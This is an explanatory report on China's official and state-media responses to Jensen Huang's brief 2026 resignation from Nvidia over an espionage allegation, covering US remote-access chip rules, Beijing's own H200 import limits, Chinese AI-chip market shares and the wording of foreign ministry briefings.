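# Beijing's official response to Jensen Huang's resignation and US chip curbs, November 2026

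## The scandal, the chips and who speaks for Beijing

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the American company whose chips do much of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) computing, and led it for 33 years. In November 2026 he resigned as chief executive because of a report that US intelligence officials regarded a Chinese businesswoman close to him as a source for Beijing. He returned eleven days later. While he was gone, the US government tightened its limits on Chinese use of advanced chips. Chinese ministries and state media commented throughout, rejecting the "Chinese spy" allegation, accusing Washington of using it as a pretext, and threatening retaliation over the chip rules. The weight each statement deserves depends partly on what had happened by the time it appeared and partly on who in Beijing made it.

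### From the first report to the Senate hearing

On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a top executive of a Singapore data-centre company was passing information to Beijing and had developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang. According to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026), the newspaper named the executive as Alice Huang and wrote that President Donald Trump had been briefed on the findings and had taken no action. An Nvidia spokesperson initially told ABC News that meeting customers was part of a chief executive's job and that the company was confident the US government would tell it about any threat. China's foreign ministry called the reports baseless the next day.

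On 8 November, Huang admitted to an affair in an email to Nvidia staff, *A Message to Our Company*, without naming the other person. The same day, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into the reports of a foreign intelligence effort, but said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Two days later, the board hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, to conduct the investigation.

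The affair and the espionage allegation are separate matters, although much of the commentary conflated them. A further New York Times report connects them. According to that report, Huang had told the board of an intimate relationship with the executive whom US intelligence suspected (relayed by the Associated Press in ABC News' *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). *Chinese state paper suggests Jensen Huang probe is politically motivated* (Percival, 2026) reported that Trump accepted that Huang had been unaware of any intelligence connection and told reporters so on 9 November.

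On 12 November Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Nvidia gave no reason, so Chinese state media could offer their own. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over in the interim. By then the debate in Washington had shifted to the chips. On 9 November Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had called for tougher export controls, the government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it.

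The US Commerce Department tightened those controls on 16 November with an interim final rule, which an agency can issue without first inviting public comment. "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" concerns Chinese companies that use chips in other countries' data centres over the internet. The technology news site The Information had reported on 11 November that the department was preparing to finalise such a rule. That was before the resignation but almost two weeks after the first spy report, so the dates do not show whether the scandal led to the rule. Beijing had an obvious interest in treating the rule as a product of the scandal.

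Two days after the rule came out, China hosted the leaders' summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which includes the United States, in Shenzhen from 18 to 19 November. Beijing had to work out its response to the new American restriction in the same week that it was receiving leaders from around the Pacific.

Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on 23 November, after input from senior levels of the US government. The investigation continues, and the board has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security risks.

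Congress was less satisfied. House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). On 3 December he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the law. It was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He had told Bloomberg in May 2025 that he had seen no evidence of AI chips leaking into China, and in November 2025 that there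 was no diversion of chips overseas. A June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee about Nvidia's compliance cites both interviews.

### Alice Huang and Megaspeed

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and is not related to Jensen Huang. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 30 public financial records, corporate filings and company documents for a profile, *Who is Alice Huang* (2026), published in The Business Times. They found that she held senior posts at a Shanghai investment firm before becoming the controlling shareholder of Megaspeed International, a cloud-computing company in Singapore.

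Megaspeed is a "neocloud", the industry's term for a company that buys AI chips, installs them in data centres and rents out the computing power. The Chinese video-game company 7Road spun it off in 2023. Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company, bought 7Road's Singapore subsidiary, and Alice Huang took charge, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026). This was only months after the Biden administration had imposed sweeping limits on chip shipments to China. Megaspeed later became the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips in South-East Asia, and Nvidia lists it as an official cloud partner.

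The espionage claim against Alice Huang rests on a reported US intelligence assessment. According to Cole (2026), in *Chinese state media celebrates Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*, The New York Times reported that US intelligence believed China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency, had recruited her and that she had targeted the Nvidia chief. Reuters could not verify this, Beijing denies it, and the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

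Suspicions about Megaspeed's chips are older and have a different basis. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US authorities were investigating whether the company helped Chinese customers obtain export-controlled Nvidia chips. The Information later reported that Megaspeed had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion to Chinese businesses, a figure that China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026) repeats. Singapore separately investigated suspected false declarations involving the company. Its authorities held Alice Huang's passport from June 2025 until February 2026, then let her leave with a stern warning and barred her from returning. In July 2025, they had asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help getting information from Supermicro, the American manufacturer that supplied Megaspeed's servers, but received little, according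 to sources cited in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*.

Singapore describes its inquiry as separate from any espionage investigation. A trader can divert chips for profit without working for an intelligence service, so proof of smuggling would not be proof of spying. Beijing's denial that she was a spy also does not establish where Megaspeed's chips went.

Megaspeed told Newsweek that Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now, and that it does not comment on her private affairs. It also said that reports about its supply chain and global operations lack verifiable evidence. ABC News got no answer from Huang, and an attempt to reach her on 12 November for the article in The Business Times also failed. None of these news organisations found a public reply from her. People familiar with the matter said in the Business Times article that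 she was living in Beijing, and one said that security officials knew she was there. The sources could not say when or why she had gone. China is her home country, so her presence there is little evidence either way about the allegation.

### Why Washington restricts the chips, and why Huang mattered

Developers train advanced AI models on many thousands of specialised processors working in parallel and need more to serve the finished models to users, so a country short of these chips can do less of both. Washington wants to deny China the technology to match or surpass the United States in AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026). US officials have also long argued that advanced chips would help to modernise China's armed forces. Intermediaries in South-East Asia can get around the US controls in two well-known ways. They can buy chips legally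 and smuggle them to China, or keep the chips in the region and rent them to Chinese customers by remote access. US rules largely did not restrict such rentals until November 2026.

Huang was the most effective opponent of tighter controls. He lobbied Trump to permit sales to China, first of the H20, a weaker chip designed to fit within US limits, and then of the H200, an advanced processor though not Nvidia's best. The H200 arrangement, cleared in January 2026, gave the US government 25% of the profits, according to ABC News. Trump listened to Huang, who was a guest at the White House state dinner for Xi Jinping in September. Trump owned Nvidia shares and, according to the New York Times, was wary of disrupting chip sales that were helping to drive the economy and the stock market. Critics in Congress saw this closeness as the scandal. Warren told the December hearing that the main questions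 were how Huang had boosted profits by putting national security at risk, "and why our government let him do that".

Huang's departure would have removed the best-connected American advocate of selling chips to China, which is some reason to think Chinese officials preferred that he stay. But while Huang was arguing in Washington for these sales, the Chinese government was itself restricting purchases. Nvidia disclosed in August that it had sold only a small amount to China for that reason.

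### Who speaks for Beijing

No single office spoke for China during these weeks, and the sources that commented differ considerably in authority. Foreign headlines beginning "China says" tend to obscure this. Xi and other top leaders outrank all of these sources but seldom comment on a single foreign company, so most of what follows comes from lower-ranking sources.

A foreign ministry spokesperson, in this affair Guo Jiakun or Mao Ning, states the government's official position and takes reporters' questions at a press conference every weekday. The ministry publishes the transcripts. The answers are brief and repeat the same wording from one day to the next because the spokesperson has little room to improvise. The briefings are therefore the best source for what Beijing wants on record, but a poor source for what it will do about trade, which other parts of the government run.

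The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) administers China's own export controls and can carry out what Beijing calls countermeasures, such as restricting exports, blacklisting foreign companies or opening investigations into them. When its spokesperson objects to an American measure, the objection carries more of a threat than the same words from the foreign ministry, but unlike a formal announcement with legal effect, it does not change what companies may do.

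Xinhua, the state news agency, answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. The party and the government use it to publish official documents and leaders' speeches, which have the authority of whoever issued them. Most of Xinhua's output is ordinary news without that authority. When Huang returned, the agency's English service published a single line, *NVIDIA Board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), which repeated the company's announcement without comment.

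Global Times said far more. It is a combative, nationalist tabloid that belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper. Foreign media often quote it because it publishes in English and says things that diplomats do not. On 9 November, for instance, while Guo limited the ministry's answer to a denial, Global Times asked in a commentary whether the investigation into Huang was a "political witch hunt" and suggested that his Chinese heritage might have invited suspicion.

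A single article in the paper can also quote people of very different rank. The day after the resignation, *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) quoted Mao Ning's remarks at the foreign ministry briefing alongside the opinions of Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, and Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute. Only Mao was speaking for the government, so Ma and Chen's prediction that American limits would fail to stop Chinese innovation is not an official position.

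Party ownership keeps Global Times commentary within what the authorities will tolerate, and the Associated Press found that state media mainly echoed the official line on the spy claim. A Global Times article is therefore reasonable evidence of what the party is content for readers to hear, but weak evidence of a decision. The paper has no power over trade, its editors have some freedom of tone, and Beijing can let it make a threat or an accusation without being bound to follow it up. If Global Times calls for retaliation against an American company, that company's legal position in China changes only if the commerce ministry or another authority acts.

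## China's own limits on Nvidia chips before and during the scandal

Chinese regulators, which unlike Global Times had legal powers, had been acting against Nvidia for more than a year before Jensen Huang resigned. From July 2025 they questioned the company about hidden security flaws, accused it of breaking competition law, discouraged Chinese firms from buying its chips and then held back most imports of the H200. When Beijing protested in November 2026 against American limits on chips for China, it was restricting the H200 more tightly than the United States was.

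### Security questions and an antitrust case in 2025

The dispute began with the H20, a weaker chip whose sale to China the Trump administration had effectively banned and then allowed again in the summer of 2025. Many in China were suspicious of the offer. Trump's cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick had said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the reversal, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). On 21 July, the Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain "backdoors", hidden features that would let a manufacturer control a device or extract data from it.

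Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and a claim it attributed to unnamed American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. It did not identify any flaw found by Chinese engineers. Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors. The lawmakers wanted location checks to catch people smuggling chips into China, but their proposal also gave Beijing a security argument against buying the chips legally.

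A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put Nvidia's likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. Nvidia was not under one, but its customers knew the possible consequences. Micron, an American memory chip maker, failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after the review began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of them too.

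Officials were meanwhile discouraging purchases in private. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing anonymous sources, reported on 12 August that officials had sent notices to a range of companies over several weeks advising against the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. Because the government does not publish such guidance, it can tighten or relax it without admitting a change of policy, and outsiders have to rely on leaks to follow it.

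On 15 September 2025, China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, publicly announced a preliminary antitrust finding against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox Technologies, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the deal in 2020 on several conditions because it feared that the merged company could restrict competition in processors and networking gear. It now said that Nvidia had violated both the anti-monopoly law and the 2020 decision, and it opened a further investigation, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025).

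The announcement came on the second day of trade talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) called it a surprise that increased the pressure on Washington. Nvidia may have broken the conditions, but the timing suggests that Beijing also found the case useful in the negotiations.

### Washington permits the H200 and Beijing restricts it

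Reuters reported, in an article carried by LexisNexis, that the H200 performs roughly six times as well as the H20, and that Huawei's products could rival the H20 at that point but lagged far behind the H200. After trade negotiations with Beijing, the Trump administration agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department eased the export rules in January 2026.

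That month, Chinese officials told customs agents not to let the chip in, according to anonymous Reuters sources cited in HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*. The sources said officials also told technology companies to buy it only if they had no alternative, for example in research with universities. One source described the message as so severe that it was "basically a ban". RTÉ reported that in public, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said only that China was committed to basing its development "on its own strengths" and was also willing to cooperate with all parties, a statement consistent with either buying the chip or refusing it.

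China soon relaxed the ban. By the end of January, Reuters reported that China had approved a first batch of H200 imports, apparently for the large internet companies. Officials had also discussed requiring importers to buy a quota of domestic chips in return for permission. By then the US was causing part of the delay. Its new rules required the State, Defense and Energy departments to review licence applications, and the State Department was pressing for tougher conditions, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. The main obstacle was in Beijing from May, when Reuters reported that the US had cleared sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

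The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, which cited the Financial Times. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was granting import licences case by case, and that most of the chips each company could buy under its US licence had to stay outside the mainland. He put the US allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, which would be up to a million for ten companies. The Information had reported in July that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000. If both figures are right, Beijing was prepared to admit about a fifth of the chips that Washington would allow those companies to buy.

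### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

On 6 November 2026, between the first spy reports and Huang's resignation, Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the missing chips, all H200s, were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) has the full account.

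The figure of 600,000 comes from two people familiar with the matter. Three people said China had let some chips in during recent months, and one of them said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Three people also said small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. The sources said Beijing had not approved imports in large volumes. All of them were anonymous, and nobody confirmed the stockpile on the record. Reuters received no response from the Hong Kong government, Nvidia, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or its state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. Reuters did not report who owns the chips.

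The account is still credible. It fits earlier reports of small approvals and of chips that had to stay outside the mainland, as well as Nvidia's August disclosure of low sales to China. Global Times also repeated the figure a week later without disputing it. Zhang wrote there that the chips had piled up because the Chinese side had not released them, which left some American experts "puzzled".

The chips were of little use in Hong Kong, which cannot power them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Mainland buyers badly wanted them. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. The stockpile was enough for 75,000 such servers.

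According to Reuters, China left so much computing power in storage, despite being short of it, because Beijing did not want to become more dependent on American technology. A closely related motive, protecting domestic chipmakers, fits the details best. Chinese officials told companies that they could have some H200s for training AI models, the task for which Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, the everyday running of finished models. A government would divide the work roughly this way if it were trying to guarantee Huawei and its rivals a market without crippling its own AI developers.

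Beijing may also have restricted the chips to gain bargaining power. HotHardware suggested this motive for the January block, and the timing of the antitrust announcement supports it. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Beijing would also have found it useful to hold chips it could release at any moment, though none of Reuters' sources said this was the plan.

Security concerns explain less of Beijing's policy. A backdoor would be just as dangerous in 10,000 chips as in 100,000, yet Beijing let the country's largest internet companies have the smaller number. Security is a reasonable ground for keeping foreign processors out of sensitive state systems, where the 2025 guidance was strictest.

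Beijing was not excluding every Nvidia product. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Beijing could still have blocked delivery, but the orders suggest that the companies expected it to tolerate large purchases of weaker Nvidia hardware while it rationed the H200.

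On 9 November, an AFP reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the Reuters story. Guo answered that China's position on American chip exports to China "is consistent" and referred the reporter "to competent authorities" for specifics, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). He did not say what the position was, and he neither confirmed nor denied the stockpile, though he flatly rejected the "Chinese spy" allegation at the same briefing.

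The Chinese version of Guo's answer is slightly more revealing because it advises the reporter to ask the competent departments "of the Chinese side" (中方主管部门), which places the matter with Beijing rather than Washington. Two of the obvious departments had already failed to answer Reuters. Domestic readers may not have learned what the question was about. The news item in Yicai's *外交部回应美国输华芯片相关问题* (2026), taken from the state broadcaster CCTV, says only that a reporter asked about US chips exported to China. It leaves out Hong Kong, the 600,000 chips and the missing Chinese approval.

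China's policy on importing Nvidia chips in 2026 is hard to describe as "consistent". In January, officials blocked the H200 at customs and then approved a first batch. By August they were licensing imports case by case. China may have aimed throughout to rely less on American chips, but a company trying to import them would have faced several different policies.

### Do American curbs speed up Chinese chipmaking?

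The Chinese experts whom Zhang quoted after the resignation predicted that tighter US curbs would fail and said they "could even prompt more homegrown innovation". The best available test of these claims is the market research firm IDC's count of AI accelerators (chips such as the H200) in China. Reuters saw IDC's reports for 2025 and for the first half of 2026.

| Supplier | Share of units shipped in China, 2025 | Share, January to June 2026 |
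|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |

The 2025 shares for the Chinese companies are calculated from unit figures in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The 2026 shares come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. The Hong Kong stockpile was therefore larger than Huawei's shipments for the half-year.

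Other estimates differ widely, but all three here show Nvidia losing ground in China. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's and Huawei's shares at about 40% each in 2025 and expected Nvidia's to fall to around 8% in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Eric Xu, a Huawei chief, said in the autumn that its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China. IDC still had Nvidia ahead by about 100,000 units at the end of June.

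That growth is the main evidence for the Chinese claim. When Washington cut Huawei and then other Chinese companies off from the best foreign chips, local chipmakers gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and with them revenue and engineering experience. Huang says that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026) summarizes him as telling Congress in December that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow and then expand abroad. He was running Nvidia again by then and had chips to sell, so he was not a neutral witness, but he and Global Times agree on this point.

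Chinese chips have also improved. Reuters described them as far behind in January 2026, but by June industry analysts considered Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, according to ABC News.

IDC's figures are much weaker evidence that American policy caused the growth, because Beijing was also protecting the home market. Chinese officials were discouraging H20 purchases by August 2025 and blocking the H200 in January 2026, just as Washington was loosening its own rule. Both governments were keeping Nvidia's better chips from Chinese buyers when Huawei made its gains in the first half of 2026, and the two effects cannot be separated using IDC's totals. Beijing would have had less reason to block the H200 if American controls alone were enough to make Chinese chipmakers flourish.

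Unit counts also overstate China's position, because a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. One Chinese accelerator moves data to and from its memory at less than a quarter of the H20's speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*, and slow memory leaves a processor idle until data arrives. Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software for which AI developers have written much of their code. In July 2026, Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models in China, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). In November, Reuters wrote that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200's capabilities, which seems to conflict with the analysts' view of the Ascend 950.

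The H200 is not the current standard. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are under US export controls, and in October mainland sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of an H200 server. IDC's count may already include some Blackwell chips. IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34% market share or whether they included the Blackwell models B200 and B300 (Xiao, 2026, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*). The count omits the chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad.

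China's limits on Nvidia also held back its supply of AI chips. IDC's shares imply that all suppliers together shipped about 2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, no faster than in 2025, when they shipped 4 million. Nvidia's shipments fell by more than 500,000 from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose by less than 300,000. Chinese manufacturers were replacing Nvidia's chips, but total shipments had stopped growing even though demand exceeded supply and the price of an H200 server was tripling. Neither China nor the US was using the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Advocates of the US controls want China's supply to be limited. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that every Nvidia chip sold to China means one fewer for US firms and "a smaller U.S. lead in AI", in remarks that TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China,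 But Shipments Remain Stalled* quoted from Reuters.

Good evidence supports China's more modest claim, that US curbs will not stop domestic chipmaking. The curbs have plausibly sped it up, although Beijing's own import limits also contributed. But these restrictions have left Chinese AI developers with scarce and expensive computing power, and in 2026 their own government's limits caused some of that scarcity.

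## The foreign ministry's denials, 30 October to 13 November

Chinese officials avoided explaining their limits on the H200, but foreign ministry spokespeople Guo Jiakun and Mao Ning addressed the spy allegation, or the chip curbs that might follow from it, in at least five briefings between 30 October and 13 November. Guo rejected the allegation within a day of the first report and again ten days later. On 12 November, Mao accused the United States of inventing it. Neither offered evidence or explained who Alice Huang was.

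### Five briefings

On Friday 30 October, an AFP reporter described the previous day's New York Times article and asked whether China knew of it and had a comment. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 30, 2026* (2026) records Guo's complete answer: "Relevant reports are unsubstantiated. They are nothing but smears against China."

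Later in the same briefing, Reuters asked about American plans to bar Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to US phone numbers and Chinese laboratories from testing US electronics. Guo's reply was several times as long as his answer on the spy report. He accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, said that China "firmly opposes and deplores" the plans, and added that it would do what was necessary to defend its interests, a stock phrase that leaves room for retaliation. His earlier answer had included no such warning. Chinese companies would lose business under the telecoms plans, whereas the newspaper article had so far only embarrassed China.

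By Monday 9 November, Jensen Huang had admitted an affair and Nvidia's board had opened its investigation. At that day's briefing, AFP asked for a comment and NBC asked a similar question. Guo pointed out that the ministry had already responded, then said, "The 'Chinese spy' allegation is purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China." He had dismissed "reports" in October, but now he dismissed the allegation itself, and both spokespeople went on calling it the "'Chinese spy' allegation". He also gave his uninformative answer about the H200 chips in Hong Kong at this briefing.

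On 10 November, American lawmakers renewed their calls for tighter limits on China's access to AI chips. When Reuters asked about the calls the next day, Guo replied, "Our position on U.S. chip exports to China is consistent." He did not criticise the lawmakers, although he had the chance to. He had given almost the same answer on 9 November, when asked why Beijing was holding back chips that Washington had already released. The answer fitted both questions because he never said what the position was.

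Mao gave the harshest answer of the series at the 12 November briefing. The BBC had asked whether China was worried that the scandal would affect relations before the likely summit between Xi and Trump the following week, and how China would react if the US restricted technology exports further. Mao said that China's progress in science and technology relied on "independent innovation and open cooperation", and told the US to "stop fabricating the 'Chinese spy' narratives as a pretext" for restricting technology (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026).

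Guo had claimed only that the allegation was unsupported and malicious. Mao claimed that the United States had made it up to justify restrictions. Reuters had suggested the same link between the scandal and the chip curbs to Guo a day earlier, but he had ignored it. News of the coming US rule on remote access broke on 11 November and may explain the harder line, though Mao did not mention it.

The rest of her answer was friendly. She said that Beijing and Washington were in close contact about meetings between their presidents, and that China was ready to work with the US on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". She did not answer the BBC's second question, so the ministry's sharpest remark about the affair came without any threat. Foreign headlines focused on the accusation, but a diplomat in Washington would also have noticed the friendly remarks.

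Mao gave no arguments against the spy allegation, though at that same briefing she gave six numbered objections to a joint bid by Belgium and Chile to host the secretariat of an ocean treaty. China had proposed the city of Xiamen as host.

On 13 November a Bloomberg reporter cited a CNN report in which several people said that the intelligence collected on Alice Huang did not prove she was a spy. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026* (2026), Mao replied only, "We have made our position clear regarding the so-called 'Chinese spy' allegation." She may have had no approved wording on the CNN report. Although the report gave her denials some support, welcoming it would also have been awkward, because CNN's sources assumed that American agencies had collected real intelligence, and Mao had said the day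 before that the US was fabricating the story.

Bloomberg then asked about its own report that banned Nvidia chips had ended up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who was reportedly in Beijing. "I am not familiar with the situation," Mao said. Spokespeople often say this to avoid a question, and she said it again minutes later about Chinese mining companies in Myanmar. Even so, the answer was weaker than the one on spying. The ministry flatly rejected a claim about secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot check, but did not deny that the chips were in a particular building.

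Bloomberg also asked whether the restrictions being discussed in Washington would break the US-China trade truce, and how China would respond. Mao said China opposed the abuse of export controls, which disrupted supply chains and served "no one's interests", and that both sides should keep trade relations developing steadily. She did not say whether the restrictions would break the truce.

Foreign news organisations asked all of these questions. The Chinese outlets at the briefings asked about state visits, a Pakistani astronaut and the Shanghai import fair. Their questions often let the spokesperson say something the ministry wants to say, so the fact that they didn't ask about Nvidia suggests that the ministry preferred not to raise the subject. It behaved differently once there was an American rule to condemn. The question on 17 November came from Phoenix TV, a pro-Beijing broadcaster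 based in Hong Kong, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry transcript.

### The Chinese wording and its English versions

Guo used the same two Chinese expressions on 30 October and 9 November. The first, 捕风捉影, literally means "chasing wind and clutching at shadows". Chinese speakers use it for people who make accusations based on rumour or a few flimsy signs, so it is mainly a criticism of the evidence. The second, 污蔑抹黑, joins a word for slander (污蔑) to one that means to blacken or smear. The denial is in this second expression, because slander implies that the accusation is false.

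English readers saw several translations of the ministry's denials. Global Times' *China dismisses NYT report alleging Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia CEO* (2026) appeared on the afternoon of 30 October, before the ministry's own English text. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) ran AFP's own translation. Xinhua, the state news agency, gave its version of the second briefing in *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026).

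| Briefing | Chinese | Foreign ministry's English | Other English versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | 捕风捉影 | "unsubstantiated" | "groundless" (Global Times); "based on groundless speculation" (AFP) |
| 30 October | 纯属对中国的污蔑抹黑 | "nothing but smears against China" | "nothing more than an attempt to smear China" (AFP) |
| 9 November | 纯属捕风捉影 | "purely unsubstantiated" | "groundless" (Xinhua) |
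| 9 November | 污蔑抹黑 | "directed at smearing China" | "nothing but a smear against China" (Xinhua) |

The ministry's English is the most cautious of these. An "unsubstantiated" report is one that nobody has shown good evidence for, but it may still be true, whereas a "groundless" report has no basis at all. Someone can also make a true allegation with the aim of smearing China, so "directed at smearing China" is weaker than the Chinese, which calls the allegation itself a slander. Not much can be concluded from these differences, because translators produce these texts within hours, and in the Chinese original Guo plainly meant to reject the claim. But a reader who has only the ministry's English could think Guo was merely complaining about a lack of proof.

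Mao's remark of 12 November also became milder in translation. She accused Washington of seeking an excuse for 科技封锁, a "technology blockade", according to the Chinese text in National Business Daily, a financial newspaper. In its English version, the ministry used "technology restrictions". Chinese officials often use "blockade" when complaining about American export controls, which presents the controls as an attempt to cut China off altogether. "Restrictions" is closer to what the US rules did, since Washington was allowing some sales of the H200 at the time.

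Chinese and foreign readers also received different accounts of the questions. Xinhua's English report of 9 November said that Nvidia had begun investigating its chief executive after he acknowledged an affair with a woman who, US officials said, was working for Chinese intelligence. Xinhua's Chinese report left out the affair, the woman and the investigation. It said Guo was responding to foreign media that had been "hyping" (炒作) the presence of a Chinese spy in "the Nvidia affair". The state broadcaster CCTV said only that a reporter had asked about matters related to Nvidia.

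The blackout was partial. On 30 October Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's party committee, described AFP's question, including the New York Times report and the woman's closeness to Jensen Huang. Its wording differed slightly from AFP's. AFP's reporter had spoken of a businesswoman who was giving intelligence to Beijing, while Beijing Daily wrote that US agencies were alleging she was one of China's 情报人员, or intelligence personnel. A businesswoman can pass on information without being on an intelligence service's staff, and the stronger allegation is easier to dismiss. On 13 November Beijing Daily's account of the question about the Shanghai data centre mentioned Nvidia chips but not that they were banned, and it omitted Alice Huang.

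### Mao spoke before the resignation became public

The time stamps show that Mao's accusation was not a response to Huang's resignation, although both date from 12 November. National Business Daily had her words online at 15:28 Beijing time, and Chinese outlets posted the other answers in this series at about the same time of day. The earliest report of the resignation with an available time is Gach (2026), *Jensen Huang Resigns From Nvidia*, which the games site Kotaku published at 13:57 UTC, or 21:57 in Beijing, almost six and a half hours after Mao's words appeared. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a one-sentence notice, followed at 22:07.

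The ministry's transcript is misleading on this point because it carries the time 22:06, which is when the English text went online, some hours later than usual. Some foreign coverage of Mao's remarks also appeared after the resignation. EconoTimes' *China Tells U.S. Not to Use Nvidia Spy Allegations* (2026), for example, came out at 19:59 UTC, six hours after the first reports of Huang's resignation.

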